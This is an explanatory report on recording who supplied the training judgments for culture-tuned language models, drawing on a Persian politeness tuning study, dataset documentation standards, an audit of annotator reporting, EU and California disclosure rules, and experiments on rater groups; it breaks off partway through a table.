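# Documenting who supplied the training data of culture-tuned language models

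## What is culture tuning, and what is the social provenance of its data?

Culture tuning is the further training of an existing language model so that its answers fit a named culture better. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and it picks up most of its habits from web pages before any such tuning. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small, active minority of users writes most of the web, and that this minority over-represents Western, educated and rich populations. Researchers who want a model to handle Persian manners or Japanese customs therefore usually have to train it further. Many now do, and *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers on the cultural abilities of language technology.

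The researchers tune the model on supervision data, which are the examples, instructions, ratings or preferences from which it learns what a good answer is. People produce these data or choose the machine that does. The social provenance of the data is the record of which people produced them, how the researchers recruited these people, whom they represent and what they could decide.

"Culture" here means the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that grow out of people's interactions within a society, following Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*. No dataset covers all of that, so researchers use proxies such as country or language.

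### One request, two good answers

When a taxi driver in Iran ends a ride by telling the passenger, "Be my guest this time," the offer is normally a ritual one, and the passenger should insist on paying. In much of the world, the passenger could accept. This custom is part of taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built a test of 450 scenarios, each with a setting, roles for both speakers, an opening line and a written expectation of what a culturally fitting reply would do. The expectation calls for taarof in 70% of the scenarios, while in the rest taarof would be a mistake, as when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and the CEO declines it.

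The team then tuned Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, in two ways.

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of a request and an answer to imitate. Here the request is the taxi scene with the driver's line, and the answer is a sentence in which the passenger politely refuses the free ride and asks to pay. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this answer more probable, word by word, after this request. Whoever writes or approves the answer supplies the human judgment. The training data doesn't include the answers that person rejected or the reasons for rejecting them. Chakraborty and colleagues found that this kind of supervised training is by far the most common among papers that train a model for cultural alignment.

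Preference tuning uses two answers to the same request and a verdict on which is better. In the taxi case the refusal wins and the cheerful thank-you loses. The verdict is a different sort of human contribution, and a cheaper one: people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method of the same name, DPO for short, is the one that the taarof team used. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

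$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model being trained is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before tuning. The number $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to that copy, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the bracket is 0 and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of insisting on paying and halves the probability of accepting the ride. With $\beta$ set to 1 for simplicity, $\sigma$ now gives 0.8.

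The formula has no term for the person who gave the verdict. A DPO dataset is a list of triples (request, preferred answer, rejected answer) that leaves out the rater's age, home town and instructions. The derivation also assumes that all the verdicts come from a single hidden scoring function. If a rater from Tehran and a rater from a village near Tabriz disagree about the taxi, the method treats the disagreement as noise around one score. Rafailov and colleagues add that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting new judgments, in which case even the people doing the tuning may never have met the raters. Any record of who the raters were would therefore have to be in the documentation.

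### Who taught the model taarof?

Both methods improved Llama 3's performance on the taarof scenarios that the team had kept out of training. The model met the expectation 37.2% of the time before tuning, 59.0% after instruction tuning and 79.5% after preference tuning. Native Persian speakers answered a sample of 30 scenarios and met the expectation 81.8% of the time on those that called for taarof.

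Both people and language models supplied the data used to tune a model to Persian manners. Gohari Sadr and colleagues drew 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references and wrote 100 scenarios with matching expectations. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, produced two variations of each. This accounts for 300 of the 450 scenarios, and the main text does not explain where the other 150 came from. Five native speakers with backgrounds in language technology, linguistics and social science reviewed the scenarios. For the 532 training instances, the team collected answers from five language models and added pairs of fitting and unfitting answers written by GPT-4. Someone then filtered these by hand for agreement with Persian norms, but the main text does not identify who did this. GPT-4 also graded the tuned model by comparing its replies with the written expectations. The team checked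 50 of those grades by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

The 79.5% measures agreement with expectations that researchers drew from the literature and five educated reviewers looked over. That doesn't make it a bad result, but the 11 native speakers in the human study matched those expectations only 81.8% of the time. Gohari Sadr and colleagues treat this figure as the human ceiling, which is reasonable for a benchmark. The remaining 18% could also include perfectly good Persian manners that the written expectations leave out, and the score alone doesn't show whether it does.

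The reviewers' powers matter as much as their number, which is why the definition of social provenance includes what people could decide. Reviewers may have been able to strike out an expectation or add a second acceptable reply, or they may only have been able to confirm what they were shown. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a study of how annotation produces "ground truth", traces much of the influence to decisions made before labelling starts, such as whom to recruit, how to frame the task and which items to filter out automatically. Ziems and colleagues also note that project managers and paying clients often choose the values that annotators then apply. A paper that lists its annotators' nationalities but not who wrote their guidelines therefore leaves out the people with more power over the data.

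### Three kinds of supervision data

Most of the discussion about documentation concerns three kinds of data, which Bagheri Nezhad (2026) lists together in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*.

Native preference data are judgments between answers by people whom the researchers describe as native speakers or members of the culture. The standard example is the CARE dataset of Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), with ratings by Chinese, Arab and Japanese annotators. The answers usually come from language models, so annotators can only choose among things that a model was already likely to write.

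Researchers create a co-designed dataset by deciding its categories, questions or rules together with members of the community concerned. These members contribute earlier and more extensively because they help decide what counts as a harm or a relevant situation at all. Bagheri Nezhad's examples are HESEIA, designed with participants in Latin American schools, and SAFARI, both listed as benchmarks for testing models. Benchmarks can become training data, but these examples support co-design as a source of supervision less directly than the list suggests.

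Culture-specific instructions are instruction-tuning examples about the customs, values or knowledge of a named culture. They may be written by people or by a teacher model, a language model that generates supervision data for another model. Sets of these instructions can grow very large because a model can write most of them. In a comparison of such sets, Guo and colleagues class the Arabic set Palm as manually curated, but not CultureInstruct, CultureBank, CulturePark or CultureLLM.

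The training method does not determine the kind of data. The taarof team used preference tuning, but their pairs are not native preference data in the sense above, because GPT-4 wrote many of them with the good and bad answers already assigned. A reader who sees "we applied DPO for Persian culture" in an abstract could easily assume that Iranian raters chose between the answers. Mixtures are also common. Chakraborty and colleagues find two dominant ways of building cultural datasets. In one, people write or check items using books, websites and other local sources. In the other, people and language models produce the items jointly. Datasets built either way can be described as "human-verified".

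### Licences and subject matter are different records

The word "provenance" already has an established, mostly legal use in this field. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the sources, creators and licences of 1,858 datasets for tuning language models. This mattered because more than 70% of the licences on popular hosting sites were "Unspecified", and a developer who trains on the wrong data can hardly undo it. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the audit to nearly 4,000 datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*.

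Neither audit records who annotated the data. In the first, the "creators" field lists the institutions of the dataset's authors. In the second, North American and European organisations account for 93% of the text, measured in tokens (the small units into which models divide text). An organisation's location does not establish who or what produced its data, since a company in Boston can hire raters in Nairobi, and a university in Cairo can generate its data with an American model.

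OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, illustrates the difference because it appears in both sorts of account. The entry by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues gives its size (about 10,000 dialogues), its 20 languages, its topics, its licence class and its monthly downloads. Ziems and colleagues describe its contributors, more than 13,000 volunteers with a median age of 26, 89.1% of whom identified as male. Anyone who wants to say that a model tuned on these conversations reflects "what German speakers prefer" needs the second description, because the first, which a lawyer would need, doesn't cover who the contributors were. Ziems and colleagues use "data provenance" to include who produced the data and under what conditions, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone which record an author means.

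A legal audit of the taarof data would record the authors' universities, GPT-4's role in writing part of the text, and OpenAI's terms on using its output. The audit could be correct and still contain nothing about the people who filtered the answers.

People also confuse social provenance with the place a text is about. Every taarof scenario is about Iran, including the ones that GPT-4 wrote. Liu and colleagues observe that culture can be in the data themselves or in the labels that people attach to them, and the two can reflect different cultures. Guo and colleagues had native raters judge questions about foreign countries too, so a question about Germany may have a label from a Chinese rater. Under the annotation guidelines in *ExCAM* (2026), a project on metrics for cultural awareness, the language a task uses is not enough to make it a cultural marker, but even a mathematics question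 counts as culture-related if the demographics of its annotators are clear.

A label such as "about China" can also hide important differences within the country. According to Liu and colleagues, tofu pudding is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north. Two native annotators can therefore both be right about the default flavour and still train the model towards opposite answers. If the paper records only that the questions concern China, nobody can work out afterwards which answer the model learned.

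### Bagheri Nezhad's proposal

Bagheri Nezhad argues that when a model improves through any of the three kinds of data, those data are "part of the causal explanation" and papers should report them as such. The common shortcut is to present a "culture-tuned" model as a black box. Bagheri Nezhad instead wants researchers to publish the provenance of the supervision, the target population (the people whose norms or preferences the tuned model is said to fit) and the trade-offs across groups and tasks.

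Llama 3's rise from 37.2% to 79.5% illustrates the causal point. Some of the competence was apparently there already, since the untuned model reached 57.6% with twelve worked examples in the prompt, almost as high as after instruction tuning. Gohari Sadr and colleagues take this as a sign of latent knowledge that examples can activate. The further gain from preference tuning has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4's own knowledge of taarof may have passed into the smaller model through the pairs it wrote, or the human filtering may have been decisive because it removed GPT-4's mistakes. A team planning the same exercise for another culture would spend its money on a better teacher model in the first case, and on more and better-chosen reviewers in the second. Without a record of who filtered what, and how much they discarded, the team has little basis for choosing.

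Documenting who a model's raters were does not establish whether their background made a difference, though. If the raters were Iranian, for example, testing whether that mattered would require keeping the requests and the method fixed and changing only the judges. A provenance record makes such a comparison possible and shows which explanations are still open. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) restates the standard and similarly modest complaint that, without annotator details, readers cannot assess whether the labels support a paper's claims.

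Bagheri Nezhad also concedes that the proposal has limits. It is a synthesis of over 50 papers with no experiment of its own, and it is not meant to be a formal meta-analysis or an exhaustive survey. Performance tends to improve when native speakers take part, but the studies behind this observation also differ in many other ways. Bagheri Nezhad warns that participation is not a complete solution, since communities disagree internally and norms change, and asks researchers to state whose judgments their papers represent and which disagreements remain unresolved, which is more demanding than reporting the number of native annotators.

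Bagheri Nezhad allows that a cultural benchmark can be useful even when nobody has recorded where it came from or who had a say in it, but holds that "its claims should be correspondingly narrower." This statement is about benchmarks, and applying it to tuned models requires care because the two cases differ somewhat. If nobody knows who decided a benchmark's right answers, the meaning of every score on it is in doubt. A tuned model, however, can be evaluated on a test separate from its training data. If a model with entirely undocumented training data does well on a test that Persian speakers wrote and checked, with a full record of who they were, the claim that it does well on that test stands. The missing training record still undermines any claim about why the model improved or whose preferences it acquired in training.

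## What do documentation standards ask for, and what do papers report?

Since 2018, researchers have had templates for recording who produced a dataset. The templates' designers mostly had ordinary labelling work in mind, such as marking tweets as hate speech. The templates vary considerably in how much they cover about the labellers.

### The standards, from 2018 to 2022

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that papers describe the people behind each language dataset in a fixed format called a data statement. They worried that developers build systems on one population's language and then use them on another. The format has one heading for the speakers whose words are in the dataset and another for the annotators who labelled them. Under the annotator heading, authors give the annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language,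 socioeconomic status and relevant training. This heading also covers the people who developed the annotation guidelines, which is unusual and suits culture tuning, where guideline writers have so much influence. The format has no entry for how annotators were found or what they were paid.

Bender and Friedman also wanted every paper on a system trained, tuned or tested on an existing dataset to include a summary of 60 to 100 words, with a pointer to the full data statement. The summary would help most when preference data is reused. They wanted authors to say openly when a detail is unavailable. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) describes the current version of the data statement format, which keeps the annotator heading and adds others, including one for limitations.

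The best-known alternative pays less attention to annotators. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) ask who created a dataset, who funded it, who collected the data (students, crowdworkers or contractors, for example) and how much the collectors were paid. They also ask about subpopulations such as age groups, but only among the people the data describe. The taarof scenarios describe invented taxi passengers and employees, so that question has no useful answer there, and no question is specifically about the background of the five Persian-speaking reviewers. Gebru and colleagues state that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance.

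*Data Cards* (2022) has a section headed "Dataset Provenance", where provenance means where the material came from. Its fields hold the data sources, the collection method and the variables the creators kept or left out. In the sample entry for a photo collection, these variables include the image's web address, location and description.

In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) object to treating crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, as interchangeable. They cite a study of Twitter images and gang violence in Chicago, in which people with ties to the neighbourhoods labelled the images very differently from social work graduate students whom the researchers had trained for the task. A field for "expertise" would make both groups look well qualified. They also cite evidence that online crowds in the Global South over-represent educated young men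 from the upper levels of local society, so a phrase like "annotators from India" is less informative than it seems.

The framework by Díaz and colleagues has 25 questions, from the wording of the task to the upkeep of the finished dataset. Authors explain which perspectives they sought out, which they screened out, what they paid, and whether the annotator pool includes the communities that a resulting model may affect. They also describe any way annotators could give feedback and what difference it made. In a hypothetical project that illustrates the questions, researchers agree on several tweets they consider clearly toxic, then exclude every annotator who fails to mark them as toxic. This is defensible for hate speech. A culture-tuning team that did the same with politeness would remove the native speakers who disagreed with it and could still truthfully report a pool of native speakers.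 The question about screening is meant to reveal such decisions.

All of these were voluntary, but the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology, made such questions part of submitting a paper. The chairs of its 2022 North American conference developed a checklist, which authors now complete through ACL Rolling Review, the society's shared reviewing system, as the *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* (NLP is natural language processing). Authors who used human annotators answer five questions, covering instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics review, and the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics. The guidance on the last question recommends a data statement that also describes the population the data is "intended to represent".

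The obligation is light. Authors may answer "No" if they justify it, and a "No" is not grounds for rejection. Reviewers see the answers, and editors reject papers that systematically omit both the information and the justification. Readers can now see the answers too, since ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that accepted papers would include their completed checklists, starting with that year's EMNLP, another of the society's large conferences.

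The table compares the questions in four of these standards.

| Standard | Annotator background | Recruitment | Pay | Decision power | Intended population | Gap for culture tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements (Bender and Friedman) | Yes, also for guideline developers | No | No | No | No separate field | How the authors chose the raters |
| Datasheets (Gebru and colleagues) | Role only | Role only | Yes | No | No separate field | The raters' language and culture |
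| CrowdWorkSheets (Díaz and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through feedback channels | Partly, through affected communities | Answers that a model wrote |
| ACL checklist (ACL Rolling Review) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In the guidance only | Raters of reused data |

The last gap comes from how the checklist is organised. Its questions about annotators apply only when a team used annotators itself. A team that tunes a model on somebody else's preference data mainly answers the questions about existing artifacts, which cover the creators' names, the licence and general documentation such as the demographic groups represented. If GPT-4 wrote the training answers, the closest question is about AI assistants in "research, coding, or writing", wording that hardly suggests a model used to generate training data.

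The decision power column has the fewest entries. *TEDI* (2025), a list of indicators for comparing dataset documentation, comes closer to covering it. Its indicators include whether data subjects could influence the choice of samples and target labels, and whether data workers could appeal decisions they considered unfair. These indicators work well for a dataset that researchers design with a community, but less well for the taarof data, because most of the Iranians whose manners the model is supposed to imitate are neither data subjects nor data workers.

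### An audit of 2,667 annotation tasks

*Who Annotates in NLP?* is the first large audit of how much of this information papers report. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the ACL's main venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". They found 1,995 candidates, of which 1,603 described human annotation in enough detail to use. One paper can describe the annotators of its dataset at length but give almost no information about the people who judged its model, so they counted annotation tasks instead of papers. A task is one set of instructions applied to one set of data.

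The language model Gemini-3.1-Pro was given the full text of each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories, producing records for 2,667 tasks. To check its coding, 12 team members hand-coded 41 other papers containing 72 tasks, with at least two coders per paper, and then resolved their disagreements. The model matched the resolved codes 79.9% of the time, while two human coders matched each other 79.2% of the time before discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.606 for the model and 0.585 for the human coders. The model was therefore about as reliable as a person, though the task was hard for both. The test was probably somewhat easier than the actual task, because the team had started with 61 papers and dropped those where coders could not agree on the number of tasks or counted more than three complicated ones.

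Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers report basic facts about an annotation project far more often than the details that help a reader judge it. Papers reported where the annotators came from for 90.4% of tasks, their expertise for 86.5% and the number of annotated items for 86.0%. They made usable guidelines available for 34.1%, reported the annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% and mentioned their training for 18.7%.

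The two highest figures, for recruitment and expertise, rest on lenient criteria. A paper "reports recruitment" if it places its annotators in a broad group such as crowdworkers, authors or students, so "we hired two students" is enough. The expertise figure includes every task that the model classed as needing only general language ability, which the appendix counts as 1,061 of the 2,667 tasks. Of the remaining 1,606, papers gave the annotators' level of expertise for 1,245, or about 78%. This classification is especially risky for cultural data, since judging whether a reply is polite could easily pass for general language ability when it actually depends on having grown up with taarof.

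The model's codes matched the human coders' on only 59.4% of tasks for recruitment and 53.1% for expertise, among the lowest rates of any field. Some of those mismatches are between two reported categories, which would not change the reporting rate. For age and gender, the codes matched on 96.9% of tasks, so the discouraging results for those fields are more dependable than the results for recruitment and expertise.

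The appendix gives these results for the four years before and the four years from the introduction of the ACL checklist:

| Share of tasks for which the paper reports | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
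| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Whether the annotators were paid or unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% |

Country of origin matters most to a claim about culture, and in the later period papers gave it for 56 of 1,901 tasks. The figure for residence is higher partly because the coding rules allow indirect evidence, such as a mention of staff at an American university. The jump in education calls for even more caution, because the model was instructed to record education as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts. In the later period, 708 tasks had expert annotators and 894 were recorded as reporting education, so that rule alone could account for up to four fifths of the education figure.

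Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked separately at papers on social topics such as hate speech, stance and humour, where an annotator's background can directly change the label. These papers mention native speakers slightly more often, but still in fewer than 35% of cases, and their reporting overall is not systematically stronger.

A team may have chosen its annotators with great care and left this out of the paper, so a low reporting rate does not show neglect. Reported information can also be wrong. Huang, Fleisig and Klein surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, and the workers reported that they frequently lied on demographic questions. If a well-paid task is open only to native speakers of Persian, other applicants have an obvious reason to claim that they qualify. It would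 help if researchers reported whether they tested such claims or took the applicants' word.

To show that full reporting is possible, Kunilovskaya and colleagues quote passages from a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues on detecting online attacks in social media data from Singapore. Haber and colleagues hired 14 annotators through Upwork, tested and trained them, and asked them to fill in a short survey. Eleven were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one declined to say. All lived mainly in their country of nationality. Twelve had native or near-native Indonesian, and six had at least intermediate Malay. These details, unlike the usual description "14 trained crowdworkers", let a reader work out that at most one annotator lived in Singapore and ask whether that matters for recognising attacks there.

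### How the audit scores a paper

To follow reporting over time, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a single number. For a task $t$, let $A_t$ be the set of details that the paper ought to report and $R_t$ the subset that it does report. Then

$$\text{Reportage Score}(t)=\frac{|R_t|}{|A_t|}$$

Ten details apply to every task: guidelines, recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, education, number of annotators, number of items, pay, and filtering of the results. Six more, most about agreement and workload, apply only when they are relevant and not redundant. A task with one annotator, for example, has no agreement figure. Five details about the annotators' background (age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation) apply only when the paper's topic is subjective language and social meaning.

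Suppose a paper on Persian politeness reports six of the ten general details and nothing about its annotators' age, gender, origin, residence or politics. Leaving aside the six conditional details, the paper scores 6/15, or 0.40, if the model classifies its topic as social meaning. If the model instead classifies it as open-ended text generation, which would naturally include much work on chatbots, the paper scores 6/10, or 0.60, because the missing background details don't count against it.

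Every detail also has the same weight, and the form has no entry for the population the annotators represent, who wrote the guidelines, or whether the annotators could change them. A culture-tuning paper could get a perfect score and still omit half of what this report calls social provenance. That is acceptable in a general audit of annotation, but the score shouldn't serve as a target for culture tuning. Kunilovskaya and colleagues note another omission: the field needs comparable reporting rules for annotation by language models.

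### Did the 2022 checklist help?

Most of the rates in the table above went up, some of them steeply, and it is tempting to give the checklist the credit. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested this with an interrupted time series, a regression that allows both a sudden jump and a change of slope at a chosen date:

$$\text{score}=b_0+b_1\,\text{time}+b_2\,\text{post}+b_3\,(\text{time}\times\text{post})$$

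Here "post" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on. The coefficient $b_2$ measures the jump in 2022, and $b_3$ measures the change in the yearly trend. If the checklist had made a large and immediate difference, $b_2$ would be clearly positive.

They found no good evidence of that. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose modestly in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before. Much of the difference between the table's two columns therefore reflects a trend that began before the checklist existed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, perhaps helped by a similar checklist that the machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2021. They also found that ACL and NAACL started well below EMNLP and had roughly caught up by the end, which would fit a standardising effect.

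This is weak evidence either for or against the checklist. The comparison line extends a trend from only four years, and steep early growth from a low base would probably have slowed anyway. The conferences also adopted the checklist at somewhat different times. The safest conclusion is that a checklist on which authors may answer "No" did not transform reporting within four years. Public checklists, which began only in 2025, might do more.

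The quality of documentation varied more with the purpose of the annotation than with the year. Papers documented annotators much better when the annotators were creating a dataset than when they were judging a model's output. For judging tasks, papers more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control, and this gap lasted through the whole period. Scores flattened at about the same time for both kinds of task, so the flattening can't be explained entirely by the sharp rise in evaluation tasks after 2022, which might have lowered the average and hidden an improvement due to the checklist.

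Culture-tuning papers often use two groups of native speakers. One rates answers to create the training data, and the other later judges whether the tuned model has improved. The papers' main claims depend on the second group's judgments, but if these papers follow the general pattern, they report less about that group.

It is still unclear whether they follow it, because the audit did not single out culture tuning. It recorded the annotators' proficiency but not the language of the data, so it can't be used to compare Persian datasets with English ones. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also accept that their rates may be too high, because their keyword search selected papers that mention annotators in the title or abstract, and these may describe annotators better than other papers do. They compared their collection with a random sample of 3,000 papers, 1,085 of which contained usable annotation.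 Where the two differed significantly, the gaps went in both directions and averaged 5.2 percentage points, so a rate of 2.9% would still be low after a correction of that size.

### What the law requires

Companies that tune commercial models seldom submit them to conferences, but they are subject to disclosure laws. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. The requirement covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it covers culture tuning. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

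The template asks for almost nothing about the people who produce supervision data. Data from commissioned human labellers, and human feedback for reinforcement learning, belong in a section for "other sources", where the provider writes a narrative description of the sources and the data. The template has no field for who the labellers were, where they lived, how the company found them or what they could decide. A general entry covers "national/regional or demographic specificities of the training data", but only where that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. Providers must, however, name any general-purpose model on the market that generated synthetic data for training. A company that tuned a model on GPT-4's output about Persian manners would thus have to name GPT-4, but it could cover the people who corrected that output with a phrase in the narrative description.

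Public preference datasets can easily go unnamed, because the template requires providers to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data they used in the same medium. For a company that trains on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 30 billion tokens. A set of 50,000 preference pairs with 1,000 tokens each has 50 million tokens, or 1/600 of the threshold, so the company may cover it in a general description. Size is a reasonable measure for copyright holders, whose interests shaped much of the template, but a poor one for preference data, because a few hundred pairs can change how a model handles etiquette, as the taarof experiment showed. A firm that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to count as a provider reports only the data it added, so the same pairs could easily pass the threshold.

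The European Commission lists cultural diversity among its reasons for transparency. It hopes that businesses that build on a model will be able to assess how diverse the training data are. They can learn the data's languages, types of content and web domains from the form, but little about whose judgments trained the model.

California has a shorter rule, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), which the governor approved on 28 September 2024. Its main provision is now section 3111 of the California Civil Code. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, copyright, personal information, cleaning or modification, and whether the developer used synthetic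 data. For labelled datasets, the developer must describe the types of labels. A later amendment, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces as *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, has the same twelve items.

None of the twelve items concerns the people who wrote or chose the labels. A company that tuned a model on the taarof pairs could satisfy the items on size, labels, ownership and synthetic data by posting that it owns 532 examples labeled "preferred" and "rejected" and that it used synthetic data generation. It would not have to disclose whether a Persian speaker had read the examples.

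## Does it change the model who supplies the judgments?

The gaps in these forms and laws matter most if different raters would have produced a different model. Experiments suggest that they would, though the size of the difference depends heavily on which answers the raters could choose between and how the researchers handled disagreements. Direct evidence is hard to get because a model tuned on Iranian ratings usually differs from one tuned on American ratings in several other ways too.

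### Changing only the judges

In a controlled test, two groups judge the same pairs of candidate answers to the same requests, under the same instructions. The researchers then tune two copies of one model, each on one group's judgments, with the same method, settings and number of judgments. The two datasets can differ only in which answer in each pair is marked as preferred.

Suppose people from Tehran and people from Los Angeles judge the same 1,000 pairs, and the majorities agree on 900 of them. The two training sets then differ in 100 labels, so any systematic difference between the tuned models must come from those 100. The models can also differ by chance, which researchers can measure by tuning two more copies on judgments from random halves of a single group. If the gap between the Tehran and Los Angeles models is no larger than the gap between these two copies, it is little evidence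 that the choice of group changed the model.

A test that compares raters across languages can never fully separate the effect of the rater from the effect of the wording. A French rater and a Brazilian rater who each read in their own language read different sentences, and a translation can easily make an answer sound more or less polite.

In PRISM, an earlier dataset of rated model answers, the questions change along with the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, about their backgrounds and values. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They opened each conversation with their own request, received up to four answers from different models and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A pseudonymous ID links every score to the rater's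 detailed profile.

Letting people write their own requests makes the conversations more natural, but different people ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening requests into 22 topics and found that older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones. Participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. If someone tuned one model on the American ratings and another on the European ratings, the American model would be trained on more questions about abortion, and nobody could tell how much of the difference between the models came from the questions rather than the ratings.

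Some participants happened to ask nearly the same thing, which allows a partial check. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked some version of "Does God exist?" People still disagreed about the answers when the requests were nearly the same, so the topics don't account for all of the disagreement.

Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Rankings also varied between random samples of 100 people, so chance may explain part of these shifts.

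In a simulation, 100 randomly drawn people picked one model for everybody. When all 100 were White Americans, the US population as a whole seemed to do at least as well as when the 100 were representative, but non-White participants did worse. In the US sample, even the most popular model's answer ranked first among those offered only 45% of the time. The simulation tested the choice between finished models, not tuning, but it gives some reason to expect that who the raters are also matters in tuning.

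### Tuning on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this question more directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to requests about gender. The model had no safety filters, and the team sometimes instructed it to respond as a certain kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

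The team then used DPO to tune separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from each group in a pair. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, scored the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for tuning | Quality scored | Difference between the models | p-value |
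|---|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

These effects are small. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer 0 or 1 for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. The effects were also limited to the quality being rated. For example, tuning on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

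All participants rated answers from the same pool of 1,761, which makes this close to the clean design. But each person rated only five answers, chosen at random. The 138 Black participants therefore supplied 690 ratings of each quality, and at least 1,071 answers had no rating from a Black participant. The models for Black and White participants probably learned mostly from different answers. This adds noise, though random assignment keeps it from favouring either group. Using seven models doesn't remove the noise, because all seven learned from the same people's ratings. Results from a new sample of raters might vary more than the p-values suggest.

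Two of the effects are puzzling because the models tuned on more generous ratings scored lower. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving an answer a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. (Ali and colleagues describe the answers as rated 44% higher, but the figure is an odds ratio.) One possible reason is that DPO trains a model on contrasts between answers, so ratings that are nearly all high provide little information about what makes one answer better than another. Another is that GPT-4o-mini's scores could reflect a standard of emotional awareness closer to that of White liberals. Two human experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 85%, but their agreement doesn't show whose standard the scores reflect. The models do differ, but finding out which one Black users would consider more emotionally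 aware would require asking them.

In their regressions, Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between German and American participants on any of the five qualities. They hardly discuss this result, but it is the most interesting one for culture tuning because country is one of the most common proxies for culture. Germany and the United States are both rich and Western, and the cultural gap between them is surely narrower than that between the Chinese, Arab and Japanese raters of the CARE dataset. Still, a team that recorded only its raters' country would have missed every difference that did appear.

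The way the team combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they were. People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time, and the team tried five ways of dealing with this. Every method made the tuned models less toxic than the untuned ones, but by very different amounts:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
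| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
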